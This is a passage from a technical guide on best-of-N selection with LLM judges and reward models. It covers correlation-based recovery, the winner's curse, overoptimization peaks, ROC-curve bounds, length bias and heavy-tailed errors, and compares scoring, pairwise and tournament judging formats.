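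By this formula, a pairwise accuracy of 90% means r = 0.95 and a recovery of 95%. Recovery is much lower at the same accuracy when one candidate is right and the rest are wrong. When quality varies smoothly, most of the judge's mistakes are between candidates of nearly equal quality, so picking the worse one lowers quality only slightly.

### Similar candidates

A judge's correlation depends on the candidates as well as the judge. If the noise stays the same and the candidates become more alike, r falls. Writing out r in the formula for the gain shows that the spread matters twice:

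$$\text{gain} = m_N\,\frac{\sigma_O^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_O^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

When the noise is much larger than the spread, the gain is roughly proportional to the square of the spread, so halving the spread cuts the gain to about a quarter. In the next table, the noise stays at 1 and there are four candidates.

| Spread of quality | r | Pairwise accuracy | Best possible gain | Judge's gain | Winner's score above average |
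|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 75% | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% | 0.51 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 58% | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.03 |

Cutting the spread from 1 to 0.25 reduces the best possible gain fourfold, but reduces the same judge's gain about twelvefold.

A team therefore needs to convert a correlation measured on one set of candidates before applying it to another. Suppose a judge has r = 0.70 on a benchmark where quality has a spread of 0.20. The formula for r gives a noise of 0.20 × √(1/0.49 − 1), or 0.204. With the same noise, r falls to 0.24 if the team's own generator produces candidates with a spread of 0.05. The gain with four candidates falls from 0.14 to 0.012, which may not justify generating three extra candidates.

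This conversion can be too pessimistic, because similar candidates may share more of the judge's errors, and shared errors don't affect the choice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found that much of the error was shared when language models rewrote their own instructions and a small test measured whether each rewrite improved on the original. Errors that differed between rewrites made up only 44 to 60% of the measurement error's variance, and the rest was common to all the rewrites.

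A team can use the same formula to work out how much average quality it can give up for more variety. With noise of 1 and four candidates, raising the spread from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.50 to the gain. If the team gets the extra variety by sampling more randomly or adding a weaker model, the change helps only if average quality falls by less than 0.50.

### The winner's curse

The last column of the table shows that the winning score is well above average even when all the candidates are equally good. The highest-scored candidate probably had lucky noise as well as high quality, so its score tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. With noise and spread both equal to 1 and N = 4, the winner's score exceeds the average by 1.46, but its quality does so by only 0.73.

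In general, when scores are on the same scale as quality, the real share of the winner's lead is r², and the average overstatement is

$$E[S_{\text{judge}} - O_{\text{judge}}] = (1-r^2)\,m_N\sqrt{\sigma_O^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $S_{\text{judge}}$ is the winner's score. The overstatement grows with N. With noise and spread of 1, it is 0.73 at N = 4 and 1.77 at N = 100. A rising top score is therefore not evidence that extra candidates are improving the output, because the top score would also rise if the judge scored at random. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe selection as divided between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If independent noise is the only problem, true quality still rises along with the score. It just rises more slowly.

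Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, brought the problem to the attention of decision analysts, who estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen project should disappoint on average even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three projects are all worth zero and the estimates have noise of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The curse weakens as the true values move apart, because the choice then depends less on noise. Their original figures overstated how fast it weakens, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them. With true values one unit apart, the best project is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published.

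Their remedy is to combine each estimate with the value expected beforehand. In the normal model, this means multiplying each candidate's lead over the prompt's average score by r². If every score is equally noisy, this corrects the estimate of the winner's quality without changing the winner, but the winner can change if the judge is noisier on some candidates than on others. For example, suppose true quality has a spread of 1, candidate A scores 1.5 above average with noise of 2, and candidate B scores 0.8 above average with noise of 0.5. The adjusted leads are 0.3 for A and 0.64 for B, so B is the better choice.

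Landesberg's main judge shows that the curse can affect even a judge whose scores vary less between candidates than the labels do. The correlation of 0.27 and the slope he reports imply that a candidate scored 0.10 above its prompt's average had a label only about 0.04 above average.

Hu and Tang measured the curse in a setting where the noise comes from using a short test, so the amount of noise can be calculated. They had Qwen language models rewrite the instructions for a task, usually four versions at a time, and scored every version on 600 questions. They repeatedly split the questions, picked the version that scored best on n of them, and measured its lead again on the rest. Across nine settings and values of n from 8 to 256, the normal model predicted the share of the lead that survived with an average error of 6.4 percentage points. When n was 16, between 1% and 51% of the lead survived.

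The normal model overestimated the gain where a few disastrous rewrites gave the true effects a long tail. Using the actual distribution of effects cut the average error to 3.4 points. Shrinking the winners' leads also worked well on average. With 16 questions, the average lead was 5.0 points too high before shrinking and within 0.6 points of the truth afterward.

The curse can occur even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang consider a change that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise. If a team keeps such changes only when they measure better, the measurements of the kept changes are too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. The kept changes therefore look about half a standard deviation better than the current version, on average, when they are actually one standard deviation worse. A cut-off on the judge's score can mislead a team in the same way.

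### Comparing the rule with published results

The rule that recovery equals r fits Landesberg's five judges well. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 69%, while Gemini-2.5-flash had a correlation of 0.27 and a recovery of 24%. The rule was furthest off for Claude Sonnet 4, which had a correlation of 0.42 and a recovery of 48%. On average, the rule was off by 3.5 percentage points, about what chance alone would produce with 500 prompts.

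Results from his other tests are more mixed:

| Test | Candidates | Predicted recovery | Measured recovery | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, 5,000 prompts | 4 | 27% | 21% | 67% |
| Maths problems | 4 | 30% | 32% | 37% |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 62% | 50% | 32% |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 63% | 87% | 19% |
| Pilot, 24 prompts | 4 | 29% | 2% | 69% |

The maths result is encouraging because those labels are only right or wrong, so quality is far from normally distributed. On the same problems with 32 candidates each, the correlation and the recovery were again both about 0.30, which is consistent with recovery not depending on N.

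The pilot's result may differ from the prediction mainly by chance. The pilot, in which GPT-5.2 supplied the labels, is the test closest to ordinary use because all the candidates came from one model. Under the normal model, recovery measured on 24 prompts has a standard error of about 16 points, so 2% is low but not astonishing when the expected value is 29%. For 5,000 prompts the standard error is 1.1 points, which matches Landesberg's confidence interval for the main benchmark, so chance does not explain the six-point gap there. GPT-4.1-nano's recovery was also far below the prediction, at 2% with a correlation of 0.29, and chance is a weaker explanation for two such results than for one.

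On RewardBench 2, the judge chose much better than its correlation suggests. Suppose it scores the one correct answer to a prompt 90 and the three wrong ones 80, 40 and 10. It picks correctly, so recovery is 100%, but the within-prompt correlation is only 0.63. The different scores for equally wrong answers lower the correlation without affecting the choice. Right-or-wrong labels alone don't explain the gap, because if the four scores had normal noise of equal size, a correlation of 0.63 would mean a recovery of about 65%. The gap more likely arises because the judge's scores vary widely among wrong answers.

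### Tied scores

Ties can push recovery below r. If average quality rises in a straight line with score but the two have distributions of different shapes, the rule becomes

$$\text{recovery} = r \times \frac{\text{expected top score, in standard deviations of score}}{\text{expected top quality, in standard deviations of quality}}$$

For normal scores and quality, both expected values are $m_N$ and the fraction is 1. A judge that uses only two scores can have a very different fraction, depending on which score is rare. Suppose quality is normal and there are four candidates. A generous judge gives the high score to 80% of candidates, so several usually tie for the top, and its recovery is 0.48r. A strict judge gives the high score to only 20%, and its recovery is 0.95r. The strict judge recovers about twice as much at the same correlation because its correlation comes from identifying good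 candidates, while the generous judge's comes from identifying bad ones. With 10 candidates, recovery falls to 0.32r for the generous judge and rises to 1.13r for the strict judge.

Landesberg's main judge resembled the generous one. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates tied for the top score. The judge used only about 20 different scores, but that alone doesn't explain the loss, which depends more on how often the best candidates share one score. In his calculation with a fixed amount of noise, a judge with continuous scores recovered 57.6%, compared with 54.9% when scores were rounded to 20 levels and 40.8% when they were rounded to five.

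Ties could also explain why the prediction was wrong on HelpSteer2. When the judge ties two candidates, the choice between them is random and gains nothing on average. If the tied pairs differed in quality as much as the others, a recovery of 50% overall would mean a recovery of 72% on the pairs the judge scored differently.

### Using the rule to set a threshold

Landesberg also tabulates the judge quality needed to reach a target recovery with four candidates. Pairwise accuracy here counts each tie as half a success.

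| Target recovery | r, Landesberg | r, normal model | Pairwise accuracy, Landesberg | Pairwise accuracy, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 54% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 69% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 76% | 86% |

His lower thresholds are too lenient for his main judge. At that judge's correlation of 0.27, his table predicts a recovery of about 35%, but the actual recovery was 21%. The normal model predicts 27%, which is closer but still too high.

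*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* gives another reason to treat such thresholds as rough. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the reference for the other nine. They selected from 1,280 candidates per prompt. Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with a measure equivalent to recovery, but models with similar accuracy sometimes differed considerably in how well they chose, and some results were far from the normal model's curve. A likely reason is that the errors weren't independent noise.

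Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 selection becomes useful in practice at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, but whether the gain is worthwhile also depends on the spread in quality among the candidates. At r = 0.4 with four candidates, the gain is 0.41 times the spread. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.08 if the spread is 0.20, and 0.008 if the spread is 0.02.

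## How to find the number of candidates beyond which choices get worse

When a judge's errors are independent normal noise, extra candidates keep raising expected quality, though by less each time. Many judges' errors don't follow this pattern. As the number of candidates, N, grows, the winner's score moves closer to the top of the judge's range, and a judge that is right about most candidates can be badly wrong about the few that score that high. When that happens, quality rises with N, peaks and then falls, a pattern called overoptimization.

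### Why the top of the score range decides

Suppose one prompt's candidates are each either right or wrong and no two scores tie, and let t be the runner-up's score. The winner is the only candidate that scored above t. Because candidates are drawn independently, the winner is a random draw from all the answers the judge would score above t. Its chance of being correct is therefore the precision ceiling of a judge that accepts everything above t, except that here the cut-off depends on N. As N grows, t rises towards the top of the score range, so the winner's chance of being correct approaches the share of correct candidates among the highest-scored.

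Suppose 30% of candidates are correct and 1% are wrong but get the top score. The other 69% are wrong, and the judge scores all of them below every correct candidate. The system succeeds if it draws at least one correct candidate and none of the overrated ones:

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

| Candidates | Coverage | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 64% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% |
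| 30 | 100% | 74% |
| 100 | 100% | 37% |
| 300 | 100% | 5% |

The system does best with ten candidates. With 100, it does little better than with one, because there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate is a wrong answer the judge rates above the correct ones. The usual accuracy figures don't show this decline. Only one wrong answer in 70 is overrated this way, so the judge's pairwise accuracy is 98.6%.

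If h is the share of overrated wrong answers and c the share of correct ones, the peak in this example is at

$$N^* = \frac{\ln\big[\ln(1-h-c)/\ln(1-h)\big]}{\ln\big[(1-h)/(1-h-c)\big]}$$

If overrated answers are ten times rarer, at one in 1,000, the peak moves only from 10 candidates to about 16. But success falls much more slowly after the peak, and is 90% at 100 candidates.

A judge's highest scores can also be unreliable without any special class of overrated answers. Suppose scores follow bell curves, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. Pairwise accuracy is 87%. But because the scores of wrong answers vary more, above 3.6 a higher score makes an answer less likely to be correct. If 30% of answers are correct, an answer scored 3.6 is right 76% of the time and an answer scored 6 only 39% of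 the time. Only about one in 30,000 answers scores 6 or more, so the accuracy of the chosen answer falls slowly as the number of candidates grows.

### What the ROC curve fixes

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out the exact relation between N and success for right-or-wrong answers. They prove that on any one prompt, success depends only on p, the share of candidates that are correct, and on the judge's ROC curve. Write T(F) for the true accept rate at the cut-off whose false accept rate is F. A candidate scores below that cut-off with probability

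$$\psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,\big(1-T(F)\big)$$

and for two or more candidates

$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - N(1-p)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{N-1}\,dF$$

The integral adds up the ways a wrong candidate can be selected. At each cut-off, any of the N candidates could be wrong and score exactly there while the other N − 1 all score lower. If the judge is perfect, T is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage.

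The slope of the curve at a given score is how common that score is among correct answers divided by how common it is among wrong ones. If the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score is never weaker evidence of correctness than a lower one. Dorner and colleagues prove that success never falls with N for a judge with such a curve. With right-or-wrong labels, overoptimization therefore requires a stretch where the curve bends the other way. The opening example has such a stretch, because its curve runs along the bottom until F reaches 1/70 and then jumps to the top.

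The limit for large N depends only on the left-hand end of the curve, where the cut-off is highest. If the curve starts at T = 0 with slope T′(0), the odds that the winner is correct tend to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times T'(0)$$

If the judge puts some correct answers above every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and success tends to 100%.

The step from one candidate to two depends on something else entirely. It raises success by

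$$p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$$

where AUC is the area under the whole curve for that prompt. Two judges can have the same area and very different slopes at the left-hand end, so results at small N don't foretell results at large N. Dorner and colleagues prove a strong version of this. Take any judge whose success tends to less than 100%, and any number of candidates you have tested. Other judges exist whose results are as close as you like up to that number, yet one of them goes on to 0% and another to 100%. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out the fall but still leaves 100% possible.

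Their experiments show the same thing on a smaller scale. They used Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges, and in most tests they averaged each judge's score over repeated ratings. On one GSM8K question, success rates were almost the same for different judges up to three candidates and then diverged. On the whole GSM8K test set, a judge with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion when there were few candidates, but a clear gap opened as the number grew. A pilot with only a few candidates would have missed the larger judge's advantage.

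The formula predicted results on single questions very accurately. However, the team estimated each ROC curve from the same 1,000 answers it used to simulate the selection, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test how well the formula predicts results for new answers.

The curve also determines the accuracy of *rejection sampling*, which draws candidates one at a time and returns the first to score above a cut-off. This takes 1/(pT + (1 − p)F) candidates on average, and its accuracy is the precision ceiling at that cut-off. Its result therefore depends on a single point on the curve, while best-of-N depends on the whole curve. When the curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates. If p is 0.3 and the judge ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, best-of-2 succeeds 51% of the time, while a cut-off that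 needs two draws on average succeeds 60% of the time. But both methods approach the same limit as the number of candidates grows, so switching to rejection sampling doesn't make up for a judge that is unreliable at its highest scores. Rejection sampling also takes an unpredictable number of draws and is hard to run in parallel.

### Bounds when quality comes in degrees

An ROC curve needs right-or-wrong labels. For graded quality, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss using the size of the judge's errors. The bound applies to one prompt, with scores and true quality both between 0 and R, and requires three quantities.

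The judge's error ε is the square root of its mean squared error over the generator's answers. Regret is the shortfall against a chosen target, such as a random correct answer. C measures how hard that target is to reach by sampling, and if the target is a random correct answer, C is 1/p. (Huang and colleagues call C a coverage coefficient, but it differs from coverage as used here.) Once N exceeds a multiple of C log(R/ε), then up to a constant factor

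$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the risk that no candidate is good enough, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term, which grows with N, is the loss from the judge's errors. It has this form because best-of-N can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as the generator does. Errors on rare answers can therefore count up to N times as much, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error is at most √N × ε.

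Balancing the two terms gives the best N and the regret at that point:

$$N^* \approx \left(\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}, \qquad \text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \big(R\,C\,\varepsilon^2\log(R/\varepsilon)\big)^{1/3}$$

Apart from the logarithm, halving the judge's error raises the best N by about 60% and cuts the bound on regret by about 37%.

A tighter result holds if no answer is more than $C_\infty$ times as likely under the target as under the generator. The first term then becomes $R\exp(-N/C_\infty)$, and the best N falls to about $C_\infty\log(R/\varepsilon)$. For right-or-wrong answers, $C_\infty$ is also 1/p, so the exponential is roughly the chance that no candidate is correct. This suggests drawing just enough candidates to make a correct one nearly certain, because any more only add exposure to the judge's errors.

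The opening example provides a rough check of the formulas. If the judge's scores are close to 0 for ordinary wrong answers and close to 1 for the rest, its error is about 1 on 1% of candidates, so ε is about 0.1. With p = 0.3, the general formula gives 18 candidates and the tighter one gives 8. The true best is 10. The bounds leave out constant factors, so the close agreement is partly luck. They are more useful for predicting how the best N should change when the generator or judge improves.

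Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret of best-of-N grows like √N × ε, apart from logarithmic factors, so the growing second term is not just an artifact of the proof. They also show that in the worst case no choice of N brings the regret of best-of-N below the order of ε^{2/3}, while another selection rule can reach the order of ε. Outside these constructed cases, a judge with the same mean squared error can do much better if its errors fall on answers that rarely win.

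### Where the peak has appeared in practice

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to about 400, then declined. They attributed the decline to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a formula for the curve. Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, used their scores to choose answers, and measured the gold scores of the chosen answers.

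They expressed the strength of selection as a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the generator's own. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

$$d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}}$$

This is 1.18 for 10 candidates, 1.90 for 100, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. The average gain in gold score followed

$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

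where α and β depend on the judge. The researchers chose this form using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so the longer run was a real prediction. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For a peak beyond a few dozen candidates, the corresponding N is roughly

$$N^* \approx \exp\!\left(1+\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}\right)$$

The exponential makes N* hard to estimate. If the true peak is at 100 candidates, an estimate of α/(2β) that is 20% too low puts the peak at 26, and one that is 20% too high puts it at about 490. But the curve is flat near its top, so a 20% error in distance loses only 4% of the peak gain. A team that is unsure between 26 and 490 candidates can therefore use 26 and lose little of the gain.

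The researchers attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the judge may go on rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger judges had smaller β, so the quality of the answers they chose fell off less. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Enlarging the generator from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain but left the peak at almost the same distance. These results measure agreement with the gold model, which is another reward model, so they leave out any errors it makes about what people want.

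Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In their theoretical model, candidates' qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the judge learns from M comparisons. If a given answer is relevant to a prompt with probability q, no selection method with KL divergence K can gain more than

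$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2qM)\}}$$

Stronger selection allows a larger gain up to a point. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits the gain, and only more comparisons can raise the limit. The recommended approach is to let K grow in line with log(qM).

They tested the prediction on judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. For each judge, they measured the peak gain, which is the highest average gain at any N up to 8,192, on 128 new prompts. For the smallest judge, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that judge, although √(log M) fit the larger judges' results better. With either form, the returns from more data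 diminish sharply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

The law is much less useful for choosing N. K is close to log N − 1, so any constant that multiplies K becomes an exponent on N. Doubling K, for example, roughly squares the number of candidates. A team that retrains its judge on more data can expect the quality of its choices to peak higher and at a larger N, but it will have to measure where that peak falls.

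Huang and colleagues tested four public reward models. They drew about 20,000 answers per question from small open models and had the reward models select from 8,192 at a time. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model.

| Judge | GSM8K | MMLU maths and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
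| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K, 6 on MMLU and 4 on MATH, so the only clear loss is with the OASST judge on GSM8K. There, accuracy rose above the single-answer level and then fell as N grew, while the judge's scores kept climbing. The positive figures show that 8,192 candidates were better than one, but accuracy could still have peaked at a smaller N, such as 50, and then fallen while staying well above the single-answer level.

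### A taste for length grows with N

A systematic bias can produce a peak even if the judge makes no random errors. Suppose each answer has a content score and a length, both measured in standard deviations from the average and independent of each other. The judge scores each answer by adding the two. True quality is content minus 0.3 times the square of length, so unusually long or short answers are worse.

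| Candidates | Gain from content | Extra loss from length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.44 | 0.85 |

In every row, the winner's average length, in standard deviations above the mean, equals the gain from content. The winner is slightly longer than average among four candidates and extremely long among 1,000. The gain from content grows in proportion to the strength of selection, while the harm from length grows with its square, so the net gain has the same form as d(α − βd). The judge's within-prompt correlation with quality is a respectable 0.65, from which the normal model would predict a gain of 2.29 at N = 1,000, but the actual gain is 0.85.

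Real reward models can have strong biases of this kind. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which people's preference conflicted with surface style. One model, built on Mistral-7B, scored the answer people preferred higher only 20.3% of the time, far worse than guessing. Editing the model's final layer to weaken its response to attributes such as length and confidence raised this to 56.1%.

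They then used the original and edited versions of that model for best-of-N selection among answers from two small generators. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the selected answers and rated the edited model's choices lower on wordiness and flattery, and similar in quality. So at least some of the original model's preference for long answers brought no benefit that the grader could detect. A language model's own preference for length could affect such grades. Counting the words in the selected answers as N grows is a simpler check.

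### When a few errors are enormous

Some errors have no connection with quality or style and are simply very large on rare occasions. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X>x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } t>0$$

Normal noise is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the judge's score as true quality plus an error and examines the average quality of answers that score above a cut-off. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is both heavy (in a slightly stricter sense than above) and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, this average approaches the quality of a random answer as the cut-off rises. If the error is independent of quality but has very light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without limit.

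The same holds for best-of-N as N grows, because the winner is a random draw from the answers above the runner-up's score. A simpler case shows the shape of the curve. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores it exactly, except that 1% of candidates get an enormous bonus regardless of quality. The expected gain over a random pick is then 0.99^N times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 1.39 with 10 candidates, peaks at 1.53 with about 25, falls to 0.92 with 100 and is almost zero with 500. As N grows without bound, independent errors can cancel the whole benefit of selection, but they don't push average quality below that of a random pick, as a bias toward longer answers can.

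Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and a search for token sequences with extreme scores found nothing remarkable. Its scores for random tokens were harder to interpret. A sample of that size can't reveal failures much rarer than one in 16,000, but few teams draw enough candidates per prompt to encounter them often. The independence assumption is a bigger concern. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate it, and the length example shows that selection can still favor worse answers under light-tailed scores when errors depend on the answer.

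Heavy tails are more dangerous in training than in selection. Developers who train a model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a trained model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty by giving a tiny probability to answers with extremely high scores. This part of their argument doesn't require independent errors. When the heavy tail comes from error alone, the trained model's true quality can end up no better than the starting model's. Best-of-N is much less vulnerable because it can raise an answer's probability at most N-fold. With 100 candidates, an answer that the generator writes once in a trillion tries is selected at most once in ten billion.

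Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, bound how fast the reward can grow with the number of candidates, N. They assume that the chance of a reward beyond t is at most $2\exp(-(t/K)^\theta)$, where K here sets the scale. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, and a θ below 1 allows heavy ones. Under best-of-N, the reward then grows no faster than the order of $(\log N)^{1/\theta}$. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that expression by 1.7 if θ is 2 and by 9 if θ is one half. This bound doesn't guarantee that answers improve as rewards rise.

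### Locating the peak on labelled prompts

None of these formulas gives a usable N for a new judge, so a team has to measure how the quality of the chosen candidate changes with N. The team should collect prompts like those the system will face and draw M candidates for each from the generator the system will use, with M several times the largest N under consideration. The judge should then score every candidate. Quality labels should come from a source that doesn't share the judge's likely biases. If both favored longer answers, for example, the labels would hide the drop in quality.

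There is no need to run a separate experiment for each N. Rank a prompt's candidates by judge score, with j = 1 the highest. If a random subset of n candidates competes, the candidate ranked j wins when the subset contains it and none ranked above it. With $O_{(j)}$ as its label, the expected quality of best-of-n is

$$Q(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{M-n+1} O_{(j)}\,\binom{M-j}{n-1}\Big/\binom{M}{n}$$

For example, suppose five candidates, from highest score to lowest, are wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong. Expected success is 40% for n = 1, 50% for n = 2, 40% for n = 3, 20% for n = 4 and zero for n = 5. If several candidates tie, replacing each one's label with the group's average gives the same expected success as breaking the tie at random.

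Averaging Q(n) over prompts gives the curve, which can be plotted for values of n such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, alongside the winner's judge score and length. A score that keeps rising while quality levels off or falls indicates overoptimization, and rising length suggests one cause. Because of the winner's curse, a rising score alone does not show that quality is improving.

Labels are the main expense, and for large n most of them barely affect the estimate. With M = 200 and n = 20, the winner comes from the 30 highest-scored candidates more than 95% of the time. It therefore makes sense to label all 30, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate the curve at small n. If the share of correct answers is lower in the top 1% of each prompt's scores than in the next few per cent, quality is likely to fall at larger N, even if the measured curve is still rising.

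The number of prompts limits how precisely the peak can be located. With 200 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. Because every n uses the same prompts, two values of n can be compared by computing the difference in success rate on each prompt, then resampling whole prompts to estimate the uncertainty. A small set of prompts can also miss rare failures. If the judge overrates wrong answers on only 5% of prompts, it takes about 60 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt, however many candidates each prompt has.

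The n with the highest measured quality may have scored well partly by chance, so n should be chosen on half the prompts and its quality measured on the other half. If several values are within the margin of error, the smallest is preferable because it takes less compute and leaves less room for errors at the top of the range. The main kinds of prompt should also be checked separately, since average quality can rise while quality on one kind is already falling. If the curve is still rising at the largest tested n, the test should be extended with more candidates before N is raised beyond that range. The test should be repeated whenever the generator or the judge changes.

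## How to ask the judge: scores, comparisons and repeated calls

A curve of quality against N applies to one judge and one way of asking it. The same language model can choose better or worse depending on whether it scores candidates one at a time, compares them in pairs, or ranks several together. The method also determines the number of calls, which can grow with the square of N.

### The calls each form needs

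In single scoring, the judge reads the prompt and one candidate and returns a number. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two candidates and picks the better one. In list-wise judging, it reads several candidates together and ranks them or scores each one.

Comparisons need a rule for turning many verdicts into one winner. A full tournament compares every pair and picks the candidate with the most wins. A knockout drops the loser of each match, so it needs only N − 1 matches. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout in which a majority of m judges decides each match, which takes m(N − 1) calls in all.

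| Form | Calls | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 128 | Times the judge reads each candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | N | 4 | 16 | 128 | 1 |
| Whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups of four | N/4 | 1 | 4 | 32 | 1 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 3 | 15 | 127 | under 2 on average |
| Full tournament | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 | 8,128 | N − 1 |
| Full tournament, both orders | N(N − 1) | 12 | 240 | 16,256 | 2(N − 1) |

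When candidates are long, the last column reflects cost better, because providers charge for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes.

A full tournament doesn't always choose better than a knockout. Suppose one of four candidates is correct, the judge prefers it to any wrong one with probability q, and every other match is a coin flip. The correct candidate must win two matches in a knockout, which happens with probability q². In a full tournament, it beats all three others with probability q³ and wins outright. It beats exactly two with probability 3q²(1 − q), and then wins a third of the time if ties are broken at random. Its total chance of winning is q³ + q²(1 − q), which also equals q². At q = 0.9, both methods succeed 81% of the time, but the tournament takes six calls and the knockout three. The extra matches help when there are more candidates. With eight, the knockout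 succeeds 73% of the time with 7 calls, and the tournament over 80% with 28. These figures are for a judge whose errors in different matches are independent.

### Ties turn a choice into a draw of lots

When several candidates share the top score and the system draws one at random, the judge's only contribution is to exclude the rest.

Landesberg's main judge gave tied scores to 67% of same-prompt pairs, while the reference labels tied only 16%. It gave a single candidate the top score on only 1% of prompts, so nearly all of its 21% recovery came from excluding weaker candidates.

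*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which 4 of 16 candidates were correct and the judge gave 12 of the 16 its maximum score of 10. Even if all four correct programs were among those twelve, a random pick from the twelve would be correct only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick from all 16. The system picked a program that was too slow for large inputs.

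A wider scale doesn't guarantee finer scores. Landesberg's judge could return any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, roughly as many as if it had kept to multiples of five.

He tried to test whether coarse scoring caused the poor choices by rounding the scores to 20 levels and selecting again. The scores were already that coarse, so rounding changed almost nothing. Recovery stayed at 20.7%, but this doesn't support his conclusion that coarseness only partly explained the poor choices. Rounding also left the tie rates on three other datasets unchanged, which suggests that those scores were coarse too. A real test would get finer scores from the same judge and see whether its choices improve.

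### Landesberg's two answers about comparisons

Asking the judge which of two answers is better removes most ties. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, telling the judge to declare a tie only if the answers were truly indistinguishable, and the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. On the 3,662 pairs that had equal scores but different labels, the judge made a choice 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

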